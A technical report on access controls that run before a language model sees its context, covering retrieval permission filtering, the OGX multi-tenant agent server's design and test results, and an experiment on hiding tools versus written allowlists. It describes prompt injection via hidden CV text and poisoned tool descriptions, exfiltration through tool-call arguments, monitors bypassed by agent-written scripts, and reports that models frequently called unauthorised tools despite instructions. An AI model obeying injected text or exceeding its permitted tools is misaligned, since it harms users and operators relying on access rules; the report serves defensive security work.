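# Pre-model controls in LLM applications: scoped context, authority checks, audit evidence, fail-closed behaviour and recovery

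## Where safety checks can sit in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting what should come next, using numerical weights that its developer set during training. A model cannot open a company's files by itself. In a workplace assistant, an ordinary application looks up documents, adds them to the user's question, sends the combined text to the model and then uses the answer. The model's context is everything it receives for one run, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents, stored memories, tool descriptions and tool results.

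The application's code assembles the context before the model runs, so it can reject an item at that point. This report calls such a check a "pre-model control" because of its position. The term is not established, and security engineers usually speak of access control or retrieval filtering. Other checks act while the model runs, through its training and instructions, or afterwards, on the text and actions it proposes.

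### One request, from sign-in to reply

Suppose a sales employee asks her company's assistant how much notice is required to cancel the contract with a customer, Harlow Freight. The application first needs to know who is asking. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting access to certain information. A password and a code from her phone authenticate the employee, but they don't establish whether she may read the contract. If the application attaches the wrong identity to her session, every later check will be applied to the wrong person, even if the check itself works correctly.

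Authorisation needs written rules. Under a role-based rule, anyone with the role of account manager may read customer contracts. An attribute-based rule compares properties of the person, the document and the circumstances. For example, an account manager may read a contract if both belong to the same sales region and the request comes from a company laptop. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document assistants, treats attribute-based rules as a generalisation of role-based rules, which have governed company data for decades.

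A policy engine evaluates such rules and returns permit or deny. Other code has to call the engine and enforce its decision. If one route through the application skips that call, the employee can still get the Harlow contract, even if the engine would return "deny". Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the two parts together, according to its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*: rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and a gateway that every tool request must pass through.

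Next the application looks for the contract. Finding passages to place in the context is called retrieval, and many systems do it with embeddings. Software splits each document into passages in advance and converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. It converts the question into a vector too, and the database returns the passages with the nearest vectors. Nearness measures only relevance. *Authorization Before Retrieval* gives the example of a junior analyst whose innocent question retrieves executive pay or merger papers because they are close in meaning.

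The permission check can go inside the search or after it. Pre-filtering searches only the passages the employee may read. Post-filtering searches everything, then drops forbidden passages before the model receives the results. Both count as pre-model controls, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates post-filtering the easiest to build and the weakest, because the store has already served the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. For the most sensitive material, the same book prefers separate stores, although they require duplicating data.

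Pre-filtering is difficult because a policy engine normally checks access to one document at a time, and nobody knows before the search which documents will turn up. *Authorization Before Retrieval* describes a way round this in Cedar. The application gives the engine the person and the action but leaves the document unspecified. The engine evaluates the rules as far as it can and returns the part it could not resolve, such as the condition that the document's region is "north" and its classification is not "board only". The application translates that condition into a database filter, and the search ranks only the passages that satisfy it. Cedar's developers still classed the feature as experimental when the essay appeared, and the method works only if each passage has accurate metadata for every property the rules use.

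The application then assembles the context from the company's standing instructions, the employee's question, earlier turns of the conversation, the retrieved passages and perhaps memories from previous sessions. Here it can check each item again, including those that did not come through the search, and choose which tools to describe to the model. A scoped context contains only what is permitted for this user, task and audience. Checks at this stage depend on provenance labels, which record where an item came from and how far it is trusted or restricted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, warn against losing those labels when software cuts documents into passages and embeds them.

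The model runs next. Its standing instructions may include a request to keep prices confidential, and its developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests. Both are in-model controls, which work only if the model behaves as intended.

If the assistant is an agent, this first run may end in a request for more information instead of a reply. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, such as reading a record or sending a message. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that the model writes structured text naming a tool and its arguments, and the application parses that text, runs the function and returns the result to the model.

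The application's code executes the model's tool requests, so it can first make an authority check, a decision outside the model on whether a named party may read an item or take an action. Suppose the search found only a summary and the model requests the full Harlow contract from the records system. Before fetching it, the code can send the employee's identity and the contract number to the policy engine. The result will enter the context of the next run, so a check on a reading tool is a pre-model control for that run. A tool that sends email has effects outside the system, and the check determines whether the email is sent. One sign-in at the start does not cover these later steps. AWS's *Agentic security* calls for separate authentication and authorisation of every request an agent makes.

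Finally, an output control inspects the model's reply before the employee sees it, for instance by searching for card numbers or using a second model to look for confidential material. At each stage, the application can also write an audit record of what someone requested, what the code checked, what the model received and what happened.

Commercial products follow roughly this path. According to Microsoft, its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant takes a signed-in user's question, searches the organisation's email, chats and documents that the user has permission to see, and sends the question and the retrieved material to the model. Each customer organisation is a tenant, meaning that it shares Microsoft's service with other customers but its data must stay separate from theirs. Running inside a tenant does not in itself give Copilot access to all of that tenant's data. Microsoft also lists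 further data lookups, along with security, compliance and privacy reviews, as steps after the model has answered. A check on the first search alone would therefore miss some of what Copilot reads.

### Why the position matters

A model may reveal anything in its context. If the application never put the Harlow contract there, the model cannot quote it, no matter what the user types or how badly the model behaves. *Privacy Conductor* states that the assistant "cannot disclose a record it was never given". Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, makes the same argument in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, and adds that guardrails on the model's behaviour make bad outcomes less frequent but do not eliminate them.

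The guarantee covers only one record in one run. Keeping the contract out of the model's context will not hide Harlow's cancellation terms if an email the employee is allowed to read mentions them. And if the agent has a tool that can fetch the contract without a check, the model can use it to retrieve the contract in the next turn.

In-model controls give no comparable guarantee, because instructions and data arrive as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by making the model follow instructions in text that the developer meant as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. He explains that older injection attacks on databases can be properly fixed,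 because a database engine processes commands and stored values differently and programmers can enforce the difference. A language model offers no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Here, a candidate who has no power to approve candidates gets the screening tool to do it. Adding instructions to the prompt does not solve the problem, because they enter the same context as the attack, and in tests models break such instructions at widely varying rates. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) also finds that prompt-based defences are specific to the model. The alternatives it considers sit outside the prompt, either between the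 memory store and the context or between the model's output and the execution of a tool.

Output controls have a different weakness, which is that a filter has to recognise every way of wording the same fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a guard that compared a model's answers with the source documents eight tokens (words or word-pieces) at a time. Copying of 20-token stretches fell to 0.0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The guard was aimed at copying, so this result does not establish how well output filters work in general. It does show that a good score on one measure may be a poor guide to performance on another.

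Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, compared all three positions in one experiment, though with outdated facts instead of secret ones. They loaded agent-memory systems, stores in which an agent keeps facts between sessions, with a revoked company rule and its replacement. In one scenario the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbade it. An agent then received an ordinary question, the matching facts from the store, and a choice between a safe and an unsafe action. Across nine models and nine scenarios, where the store returned both rules, the results were:

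| Defence | Where it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.1% |
| Stronger instructions in the prompt | In the model | 37.2% |
| Output filter | After the model | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked facts | Before the model | 0 of 1,620 trials |

The researchers tested the output filter under favourable conditions, giving it the text of the revoked rules to judge against. The filter before the model needed to read the mark showing that a fact was revoked. One of the five systems, Zep, did not expose that mark to the application, so nobody could write this filter for Zep.

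A check that runs before the model can still be unreliable. A detector that scans incoming documents for injected commands has to judge wording, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule to something like a file's permissions, from probabilistic ones, which depend on a model classifying language. They prefer deterministic controls wherever a developer can express the security property outside the model. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* is an extreme case because it never reads the text of the request, so an attacker cannot influence it by changing the wording.

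AWS similarly treats classifiers as a complement to fixed controls, both on its own and in joint guidance with the SANS Institute, a security training body. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes that guidance: "The model is never the control". AWS has an interest in recommending fixed controls because it sells them, but the academic authors who don't sell them also prefer them.

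### Principles older than language models

The idea of placing a check outside an untrusted program dates from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time, and had to assume that one of those users might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a solution called the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. The list is like a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the allowed operations in the cells.

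Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise there is no basis for believing that it meets the other two.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time, shows how hard it is to meet these requirements together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended. This broke the rule of invoking the monitor every time. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would answer that objection, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

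An LLM told to guard documents does worse on the same tests because it has billions of weights that nobody can check exhaustively, and any text in its context may alter its behaviour. A few hundred lines of code that compare a user's identity with a document's permissions are much more likely to pass. *Agenra* (2026) applies the concept to agents. The application installs rules for a signed-in user's task, the agent proposes tool calls, and a monitor checks each call before it executes. The monitor is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

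Such a monitor is only as reliable as what the application supplies. *Agenra* lists what the monitor needs: correct descriptions of the tools and their effects, correct classifications of data sources, and trusted lookup rules. If an attacker has altered the company directory, the monitor will follow its lookup rule to the wrong address. If the policy omits a rule, the monitor cannot enforce it. Anderson had raised a similar reservation about identity, since the reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified all users at all times.

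The second requirement is also harder to meet for agents than it looks. *Kairos* (2026) points out that many agent monitors watch only a declared list of tools. If the agent writes and runs a script, the script's actions do not pass through that list, so the claim that the monitor checks everything rests on an assumption about how the system is set up. *Kairos* moves the monitor to the edge of the agent's isolated environment, where every effect has to pass through it.

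Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protecting information. Three of them apply directly to the sales employee's request.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. An assistant that searches under its own service account, with rights to every contract in the company, violates this principle even if a later filter hides most of the results. A bug in that filter could expose any contract. If the assistant searches with the employee's own rights instead, it can expose only what she could already open.

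Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. LLM applications rely on earlier checks in several places. A search index may hold a copy of each document's permissions from the index's last update. In a long conversation, the application may fetch a passage while the employee is working on the Harlow account, then send it to the model again an hour later, after her manager has moved her off the account.

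Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which engineers now usually call default deny, a system refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed. This makes mistakes in access lists easier to notice. If the company lists who may read each contract and forgets the employee, she cannot open the file, complains, and an administrator corrects the list. If the company instead lists who may not read each contract, anyone left off by mistake can read the file, and in normal use nobody notices. The SANS and AWS guidance describes default deny at the tool call as the most critical pattern in agent security.

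Developers also have to decide what the application does when a check reaches no answer, perhaps because the policy engine is offline. It can fail closed, which means refusing the request, or fail open, which means letting it through. If the request is for a contract, failing closed protects the document but also stops people who are authorised to read it from doing their work.

### What pre-model controls cannot reach

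A model's weights hold traces of its training data, which filtering the context does not affect. If the company had trained its assistant further on old contracts, a reply might reveal the Harlow terms even with no document in the context. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that models tend to memorise sequences that are rare or that occur many times in the training data. In their account, leaks from weights and leaks from retrieval need different remedies, and neither remedy protects a secret that a developer has written into the standing instructions. *Privacy Conductor* mentions one line of work that builds access control into the model by training a separate adapter, a small add-on to the weights, for each group of people with the same access. Leaving the contracts out of training is simpler for a company that can do so.

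The other large gap is misuse of data that the user is allowed to see. The Harlow contract can pass every check described so far and enter the context for good reason. An attacker's text elsewhere in that context may then lead the agent to send the contract's terms to an outside address. *The Claws in Plain Sight* studies such attacks, which use the arguments of a tool call to turn legitimate access to data into unauthorised use. Its defence is an outbound monitor that checks the purpose, destination and individual fields of the call before the tool runs. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that retrieving no documents for unauthorised users is not evidence of what authorised users can extract.

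Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem "putting strings on information", meaning keeping some control over data after releasing them. Their example was a taxpayer who gives income details to an adviser but does not want them passed to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few computer systems could do this, and that those few did it incompletely. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the classification of all the data that went into a file and gave the output the highest of those classifications, an early form of provenance label. Similar labels can track the contract's terms through an agent's tool calls if the application carries the labels along and checks them at each exit, but they cannot track the terms in the employee's memory or on her private phone. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that cases like hers might need protection from outside the computer, such as contracts, ignorance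 or barbed wire.

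## OGX: checking permission before documents are retrieved

OGX is an open-source server that runs AI agents for other software. A company installs it between its applications and its models and document stores, and the applications send it requests in OpenAI's API format. Meta started the project as Llama Stack, and the OGX team renamed it partly because people assumed it worked only with Meta's Llama models. Red Hat ships OGX in OpenShift AI, its platform for running models, and Red Hat's *Overview of OGX* lists Milvus and PostgreSQL among the databases that can hold the documents.

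Arceo and Narsing (2026), both at Red Hat, explain in *Securing the Agent* how OGX keeps tenants' data apart and report tests of it. They start with the cost of giving each department its own document store, models and tools. Ten departments with three models each would need thirty model deployments, but only three if they shared. Sharing also lets the same search reach every department's documents, so only a permission check separates them.

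### The gap between relevance and permission

A passage that matches a question may still be one the user has no right to read. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorisation gap, and they write the requirement for a secure search of a shared collection D as a set:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

The search may return document d only if its relevance to the query q exceeds a threshold θ and the policy P permits the user u to read it.

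In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine access policies and ran 360 queries with no permission check. Every query returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86% of the returned passages were forbidden. For a user with access under one policy, picking passages at random would have given 89%, so relevance ranking offered almost no protection.

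The formula doesn't specify the order of the two tests. If a search returned every document above the threshold, checking permission before or after it would give the same set. Real searches return a fixed number of best matches, often five or ten, so the order changes the result. Rohith Namboothiri's 2026 paper defines Authorization-First Retrieval, which requires the system to use permissions to determine which documents the search may consider before ranking them. Namboothiri argues that many defences aim for this order without stating it formally. *Authorization Before Retrieval* had already recommended it in January 2026. Arceo and Narsing present OGX as a new combination of known techniques.

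### How OGX applies the check

OGX labels each document with its tenant's attributes when the document enters the store. Every passage cut from the document inherits the label, so later checks do not have to determine who owns the passage.

When a user searches, OGX first checks whether they may use the document store. After the search, it checks access again for each passage returned. If the database can filter during the search, OGX also passes it the tenant condition, a technique called predicate pushdown. The default policy permits access if the user owns the resource or if their roles, teams, projects or namespaces match its access attributes, and refuses it otherwise. The design also calls for refused queries to stop before they reach the model, which saves the cost of running it.

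All tenants then share the same models, so the whole burden of separation falls on the steps before them.

Arceo and Narsing also move the agent's loop. Many agent frameworks run it on the client, meaning the application on the user's side. OGX can run it on its own server. The client chooses the question, but the server performs the search, stores each tenant's conversation separately, checks authority again at each turn and decides whether a tool call may run. (Whether to hide a forbidden tool from the model or refuse the call is a separate design choice.)

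Arceo and Narsing claim that no query will return another tenant's passage, provided that four assumptions hold:

- **A1:** The sign-in service maps each access token to the right tenant.
- **A2:** Each document receives its ownership label on entry, and nobody can change the label afterwards.
- **A3:** The model may leak any context it receives.
- **A4:** A database that offers filtering during the search applies the filter faithfully.

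A3 is a worst-case assumption that strengthens the guarantee, because the protection holds even if the model repeats everything. The other three assumptions depend on parts that OGX does not fully control. A2 is hard to meet in an ordinary company, where contracts and projects move between departments. The guarantee also does not cover a compromised server, an insider with infrastructure access, timing leaks, or anything the model memorised in training.

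### What the tests measured

For the main experiment, Arceo and Narsing invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They compared four setups, with the loop on the client or the server and the permission check on or off. Each setup received 300 permitted queries, 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 prompt-injection probes. The injection probes were attempts to override instructions, impersonate a role, exploit a debugging mode or manipulate the context. A cross-tenant probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden passage, whether or not the model repeated it.

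| Loop runs on | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

If the four assumptions hold, zero leakage follows from the design, so the experiment mainly tests whether the code implements the design. The injection probes provide less additional evidence than a reader might expect from their number. With the check off, they caused leaks less often than plain questions did, and those leaks came from ordinary relevance ranking. With the check on, their wording made no difference because the policy does not depend on it.

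The permission check added only about 19 milliseconds to a search: roughly 14 to contact the authentication server, less than one to evaluate the policy and about five to look up the tenant's store. The commercial model took three to seven seconds to reply, and even a small model on the researchers' own hardware took about 450 milliseconds.

Running the loop on the server adds far more delay, about three seconds per request in these tests. That figure is based on the time to a complete reply, and with streaming, users would see the first words sooner. With 25 simultaneous requests and the check on, the client-side setup completed 4.2 requests per second and the server-side setup completed 2.6.

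The client-side check has the same leak rate as the server-side check and runs faster. The leak rates match because the test client calls the protected search every time. Someone who controls the client can alter it to call an unprotected route, and leakage then returns to the level in the first row. In Anderson's terms, a monitor inside the client is neither tamper-proof nor certain to run. Arceo and Narsing report no trial with a tampered client, so the case for the server rests on this argument and not on a measured difference. The argument is strong where tenants have reason to distrust one another. Where they don't, Arceo and Narsing accept client-side loops as a reasonable choice. In either case, the server cannot control tools that run on the client.

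### Filtering inside the search or after it

OpenFGA is an open-source permission engine, and its *RAG Authorization* documentation describes post-filtering as the most common way to add permissions to retrieval. For pre-filtering, the application first gets from the engine a list of every document the user may read, then passes that list to the database as a search condition. OpenFGA recommends this when the list is short. A shorter OpenFGA page describes a variant in which the application compares the list with the results after the search. This saves calls to the permission engine, but it is still post-filtering because the search has already drawn its results from all the documents.

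Suppose the sales employee from the Harlow Freight example is allowed to read 1% of the passages in the store, and that permission is unrelated to relevance. The assistant needs five passages, so it fetches 25 in case forbidden ones are removed. The chance that all 25 are forbidden is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78%, and in those searches the assistant receives no documents, even if the store contains what she needs. It would have to fetch 500 passages to get five permitted ones on average.

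OpenFGA advises fetching two or three times as many results as needed, which works for users with broad access. If the employee is allowed to read half the store, 15 results will contain at least five permitted passages about 94% of the time.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of how to keep possibly poisoned documents out of search results, gives the exact condition under which post-filtering leaves too few passages. If an application fetches α times as many passages as it needs, it runs short whenever the hidden share of those results exceeds 1 − 1/α. Fetching five times as many allows for a hidden share of up to 80%. This limit applies to each query's results, where the hidden share can be far above the average for the store because company permissions tend to follow subject matter. If an employee with access to half of all documents asks about executive pay, the 25 nearest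 passages might all belong to the board. The study therefore tests hidden documents that cluster by meaning and others placed deliberately near the test queries, as well as randomly scattered ones.

Arceo and Narsing measured the loss on sqlite-vec, a small database extension that cannot filter during the search. They fetched five times the number of passages needed and recorded recall, the share of expected passages that were returned. Recall was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Databases that filter during the search had a recall of 1.000 at every size.

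Arceo and Narsing attribute this steep fall to other tenants' documents crowding the top results. The size of the store alone cannot explain it. If the user's tenant always owned a third of the store and its passages matched as often as anyone else's, about eight of the 25 results would be permitted however large the store became. The figures therefore apply to a user whose passages are heavily outnumbered by similar ones, and a company with a different mix of documents could see a much smaller fall.

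The results of two other experiments fall on either side of this one. *CHSR-RRF* (2026) tested a search tool for education, using curriculum rules instead of permissions. About 76% of unfiltered results fell outside the curriculum, and removing them after the search gave a score of zero on every retrieval measure. Applying the same rules before the search gave 0.5529 on nDCG, a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), filtering after the search lost no recall, because there were only eight forbidden items and they could not fill a window of 20.

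OGX's main leakage test also ran on sqlite-vec, so its result of zero came from the check on the store before the search and the filter on passages after it, not from the database.

Pre-filtering can improve the results as well as protect them, because forbidden passages no longer take up places in the ranking. In the experiment by Nouyep and colleagues, removing unauthorised documents before ranking raised recall from 0.28 to 0.44.

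The paper also tests a method that builds the policy into the vectors, so an ordinary similarity search filters the documents. In one version, the server appends an "anchor" of length M to every vector, with a different direction for each policy. Two vectors under the same policy share an anchor, which adds M² to their similarity before scaling. Anchors for different policies are at right angles, so they add nothing. The original vectors' similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the worst same-policy match scores at least M² − 1 and the best cross-policy match scores at most 1. If M² is greater than 2, permitted documents always rank first.

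The tested transformations let no forbidden passage through and matched the recall of pre-filtering. But a user who obtained a few hundred pairs of original and transformed vectors, for instance by colluding with the database provider, could recover the original vectors well enough to reproduce most search results. Even without such pairs, the provider could sort the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly. A company that distrusts its database provider would also need encryption or another form of protection.

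### Tracing the survey's results

In their October 2026 survey of 118 studies, Liu and colleagues found 26 that mainly measure whether a system prevents forbidden documents from being retrieved or used. They conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They mainly contrast retrieve-then-filter systems, which exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, with systems that enforce permissions in the database, which had no leakage. These figures come from different papers and measure different things.

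The 86.1% figure comes from Namboothiri's paper. The survey's record of that paper describes it as a rate of unauthorised passages retrieved, and lists lower rates, 41.3% and 29.5%, for forbidden keywords in the answers. The 86.1% therefore shows how often the search handled forbidden material, not how often users read it. This is a reason for concern if the filter behind the search fails.

The survey cites two sources for the zero leakage rate, Arceo and Narsing's paper and *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026). It credits enforcement in the database, but OGX's leakage test used a store that could not do this. The survey's record also says OGX reduced leakage from 80% to 0%. The 80% matches the rate for injection probes in the client-side setup, while ordinary cross-tenant probes leaked 98 to 100% of the time.

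Budigi and Sirigiri argue for row-level security, in which the database applies a table's access rule to every query. A query then returns only permitted rows, even if the programmer forgets to filter for them. They compared two designs on 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. One kept vectors and permissions in separate tables and combined them in application code, and the other did everything in a single PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 queries, the split design leaked in 0.2% and the single-query design did not leak.

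That 0.2% is two queries, and it comes from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so it depends on which bugs the researchers chose. Their sample query also names the tenant and the user in an ordinary search condition that the application has to supply. If a programmer left that condition out, only a true row-level rule would catch the mistake. The paper gives better evidence on speed. Adding tenant and category conditions took 0.46 milliseconds in the single query, compared with 1.77 in the split design, which weakens the objection that database filtering must slow the search.

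Access filters are less accurate when a model has to infer the rules than when the rules are written down. According to the survey, ARBITER, a role filter by Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) that uses AI to judge access, had an F1 score of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a plain static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 combines missed and mistaken decisions in one measure. A confidentiality filter by Byun and colleagues (2025) caught 99% of sensitive queries that named the project, but only 74% of those that did not. Employees rarely word their questions to suit a filter, so the lower figure may be closer to ordinary use.

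However, fixed rules depend on correct labels. Thornton (2026) studied systems that begin with a vector search and then follow links between related records. These links can lead from a permitted passage to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes Thornton's defence as a permission check at every link. According to Liu and colleagues, such defences remain vulnerable when random errors affect 5 to 10% of the labels.

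Liu and colleagues deliberately damaged labels in a test system of 192 documents. They ran a permission filter before the model and recorded how many forbidden documents still got through, and how many of those the model copied 20-token stretches from. The ranges cover several models.

| State of the labels | Forbidden documents that passed the filter | Forbidden documents copied |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% |
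| 12.5% missing, filter fails open | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% |
| 12.5% missing, filter fails closed | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% |

Failing closed removed the leak caused by missing labels and lowered the answer-quality score for ordinary questions only slightly, by about 0.02 (from a range of 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349). It cannot help with wrong labels, because the filter treats them as correct. Those need a different remedy, such as regularly checking them against the system that owns the document.

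In the same test system, the attacker who got past the copying guard had recovered only 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 5.0% after two, so a single-question test would have made the guard look excellent. After three questions, the attacker had recovered 60.0% without the guard, 48.3% with it, and 22.5% with both the guard and the permission filter. The filter correctly let through some documents that could be queried but not quoted, so the remaining leakage is largely a problem of authorised use.

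The literature gives few reasons to take the reported zeros at face value. Of the 26 access studies, 96% report a net improvement. The reviewers had some concern about independence in 109 of all 118 studies, because researchers nearly always test their own defence against attacks they built. Only 11 studies let the attacker adapt over several queries, and only 16 considered an authorised user as the attacker. Arceo and Narsing's paper fits this pattern, but it states assumptions that make its limits easier to check than those of most studies.

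### Faults outside the synthetic tests

The OGX experiment used clean labels, three tenants with sharply separate rights, and a mock sign-in service that matched tokens to tenants. Real permissions overlap, are inherited through nested folders, and change while people are working. For documents stored in Google Drive or SharePoint, OpenFGA recommends copying both the content and the permissions and keeping both in sync with the source. The OGX tests do not examine what happens when the copy is out of date. They also do not cover deletion, and deleted vectors can remain recoverable from an index.

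They also give little information about people who were wrongly denied access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such controls by false denials and the burden on users as well as by attacks prevented. Arceo and Narsing checked 48 combinations of user and resource, and the rules decided all of them correctly. That shows the policy engine follows its rules, but a trial with real users is needed to find out whether a company's rules match what its staff need.

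Checking permission on each document may also be too narrow for agents that combine documents and pass tasks to one another. Namboothiri lists as distinct failures leaking information by combining it across domains and gaining authority through delegation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) similarly treats authority that passes between agents as a separate problem from prompt injection.

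Known vulnerabilities show how a deployment can break the assumptions even when the retrieval filter works. The default starter configuration of OGX 1.3.1 runs without authentication, according to *ogx 1.3.1 Server-Side Request Forgery via MCP tool server_url*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. With no sign-in, there is no trustworthy identity for A1 to map to a tenant. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12805* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the OpenShift AI component that installs Llama Stack. Nothing restricted network access to the running service, so a user in one part of the cluster could reach another user's instance.

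Databases meant to keep tenants' data separate have also failed to do so. Vulners' *CVE-2026-45830* lists a flaw in ChromaDB, one of the stores OGX supports, that let any signed-in user read or change any tenant's collection. Open WebUI, a separate open-source chat application, added permission checks after an earlier flaw in its document search. Corgea's *Open WebUI* reports that a signed-in user could still bypass those checks when the application stored several tenants' data in one Milvus database.

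Until December 2025, some operations on Llama Stack's document stores bypassed the permission check that Arceo and Narsing later described and went directly to the database, so users could reach stores they had no right to open. The developers rerouted all of these operations through the check and added tests to confirm that the server never calls the database after a refusal.

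## An experiment on hiding tools from a model rather than forbidding them

OGX keeps forbidden documents out of a model's context, and an application can do the same with tools. If it leaves out the description of a refund tool, the model is unlikely to try to issue a refund. It is simpler to describe every tool and add written instructions about which ones the model may use, but software often doesn't enforce such instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' rule files in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

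*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches. The experiment used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. MCP has no built-in way to limit tools by an agent's role. Uppala assembled descriptions of 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub and labelled each with a field, such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 tasks, 50 of each of four kinds, gave an agent from one field a reason to use a tool from another. The model was shown between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

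Every model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received the tools of both fields and no rule about which to use. In the second, it received the same tools with an allowlist, a written list of permitted tools with an instruction to call no others. In the third, the application removed the unauthorised tools before the model ran. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

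| Model | All tools, no rule | All tools, written allowlist | Unauthorised tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates of 48 to 68% come from models that had no instructions against using these tools, although the paper's abstract describes them as having explicit ones. Those rates show how strongly the tasks encouraged use of the tools, and only the allowlist column measures how often models disobeyed instructions.

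The kind of task made a large difference:

| Kind of task | Example | No rule | Written allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Update a client's record and charge their card | 52–62% | 6–34% |
| Indirect | Revoke access for users flagged in an audit | 52–82% | 6–58% |
| Claimed authority | Issue a refund because the finance chief says so | 56–96% | 4–34% |
| Two steps | Merge a code change, then test it by charging an account | 34–38% | 0–22% |

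Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unauthorised tool in 96% of the claimed-authority tasks without a rule and in 22% with the allowlist. On indirect requests, Qwen chose an unauthorised tool slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%). An operator could not have predicted from the models' general ability which would follow the allowlist.

### The proxy's two checks

Uppala removed the tools with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the tools. Each agent carries a signed token containing its role, and a policy file lists the tool labels each role may use. When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted label (the discovery check). When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool's label again before passing the call on (the invocation check).

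The second check is needed because a tool's name is only text, and a model can write a name that isn't in its list. It may produce an obvious name or copy one from an attacker's email. The agent's permissions may also have changed since it fetched the list. *AgentWeave* (2026), a design that shortens tool lists mainly for efficiency, warns against treating a shorter list as a security boundary. It calls for a fixed authorisation check that runs after the model has chosen an action and fails closed.

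If the invocation check works, it stops every unauthorised call, even when the model can see all the tools. The discovery check mainly reduces how often the model attempts such calls. It also shortens requests. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to each one. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a tool list on a single machine.

Both checks assume that the tokens are genuine and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. Tampering matters because the model reads the tools' descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examined the code of eleven agent frameworks and found that all of them pass these descriptions into the context without validation. An attacker who edits the description of a permitted tool can therefore put instructions in front of the model, and neither of the proxy's checks will detect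 the change.

### What the zero means

The 0% in the last column follows from the design, as Uppala says, so running the 200 tasks adds no evidence for it. OGX's zero leakage also follows from its design.

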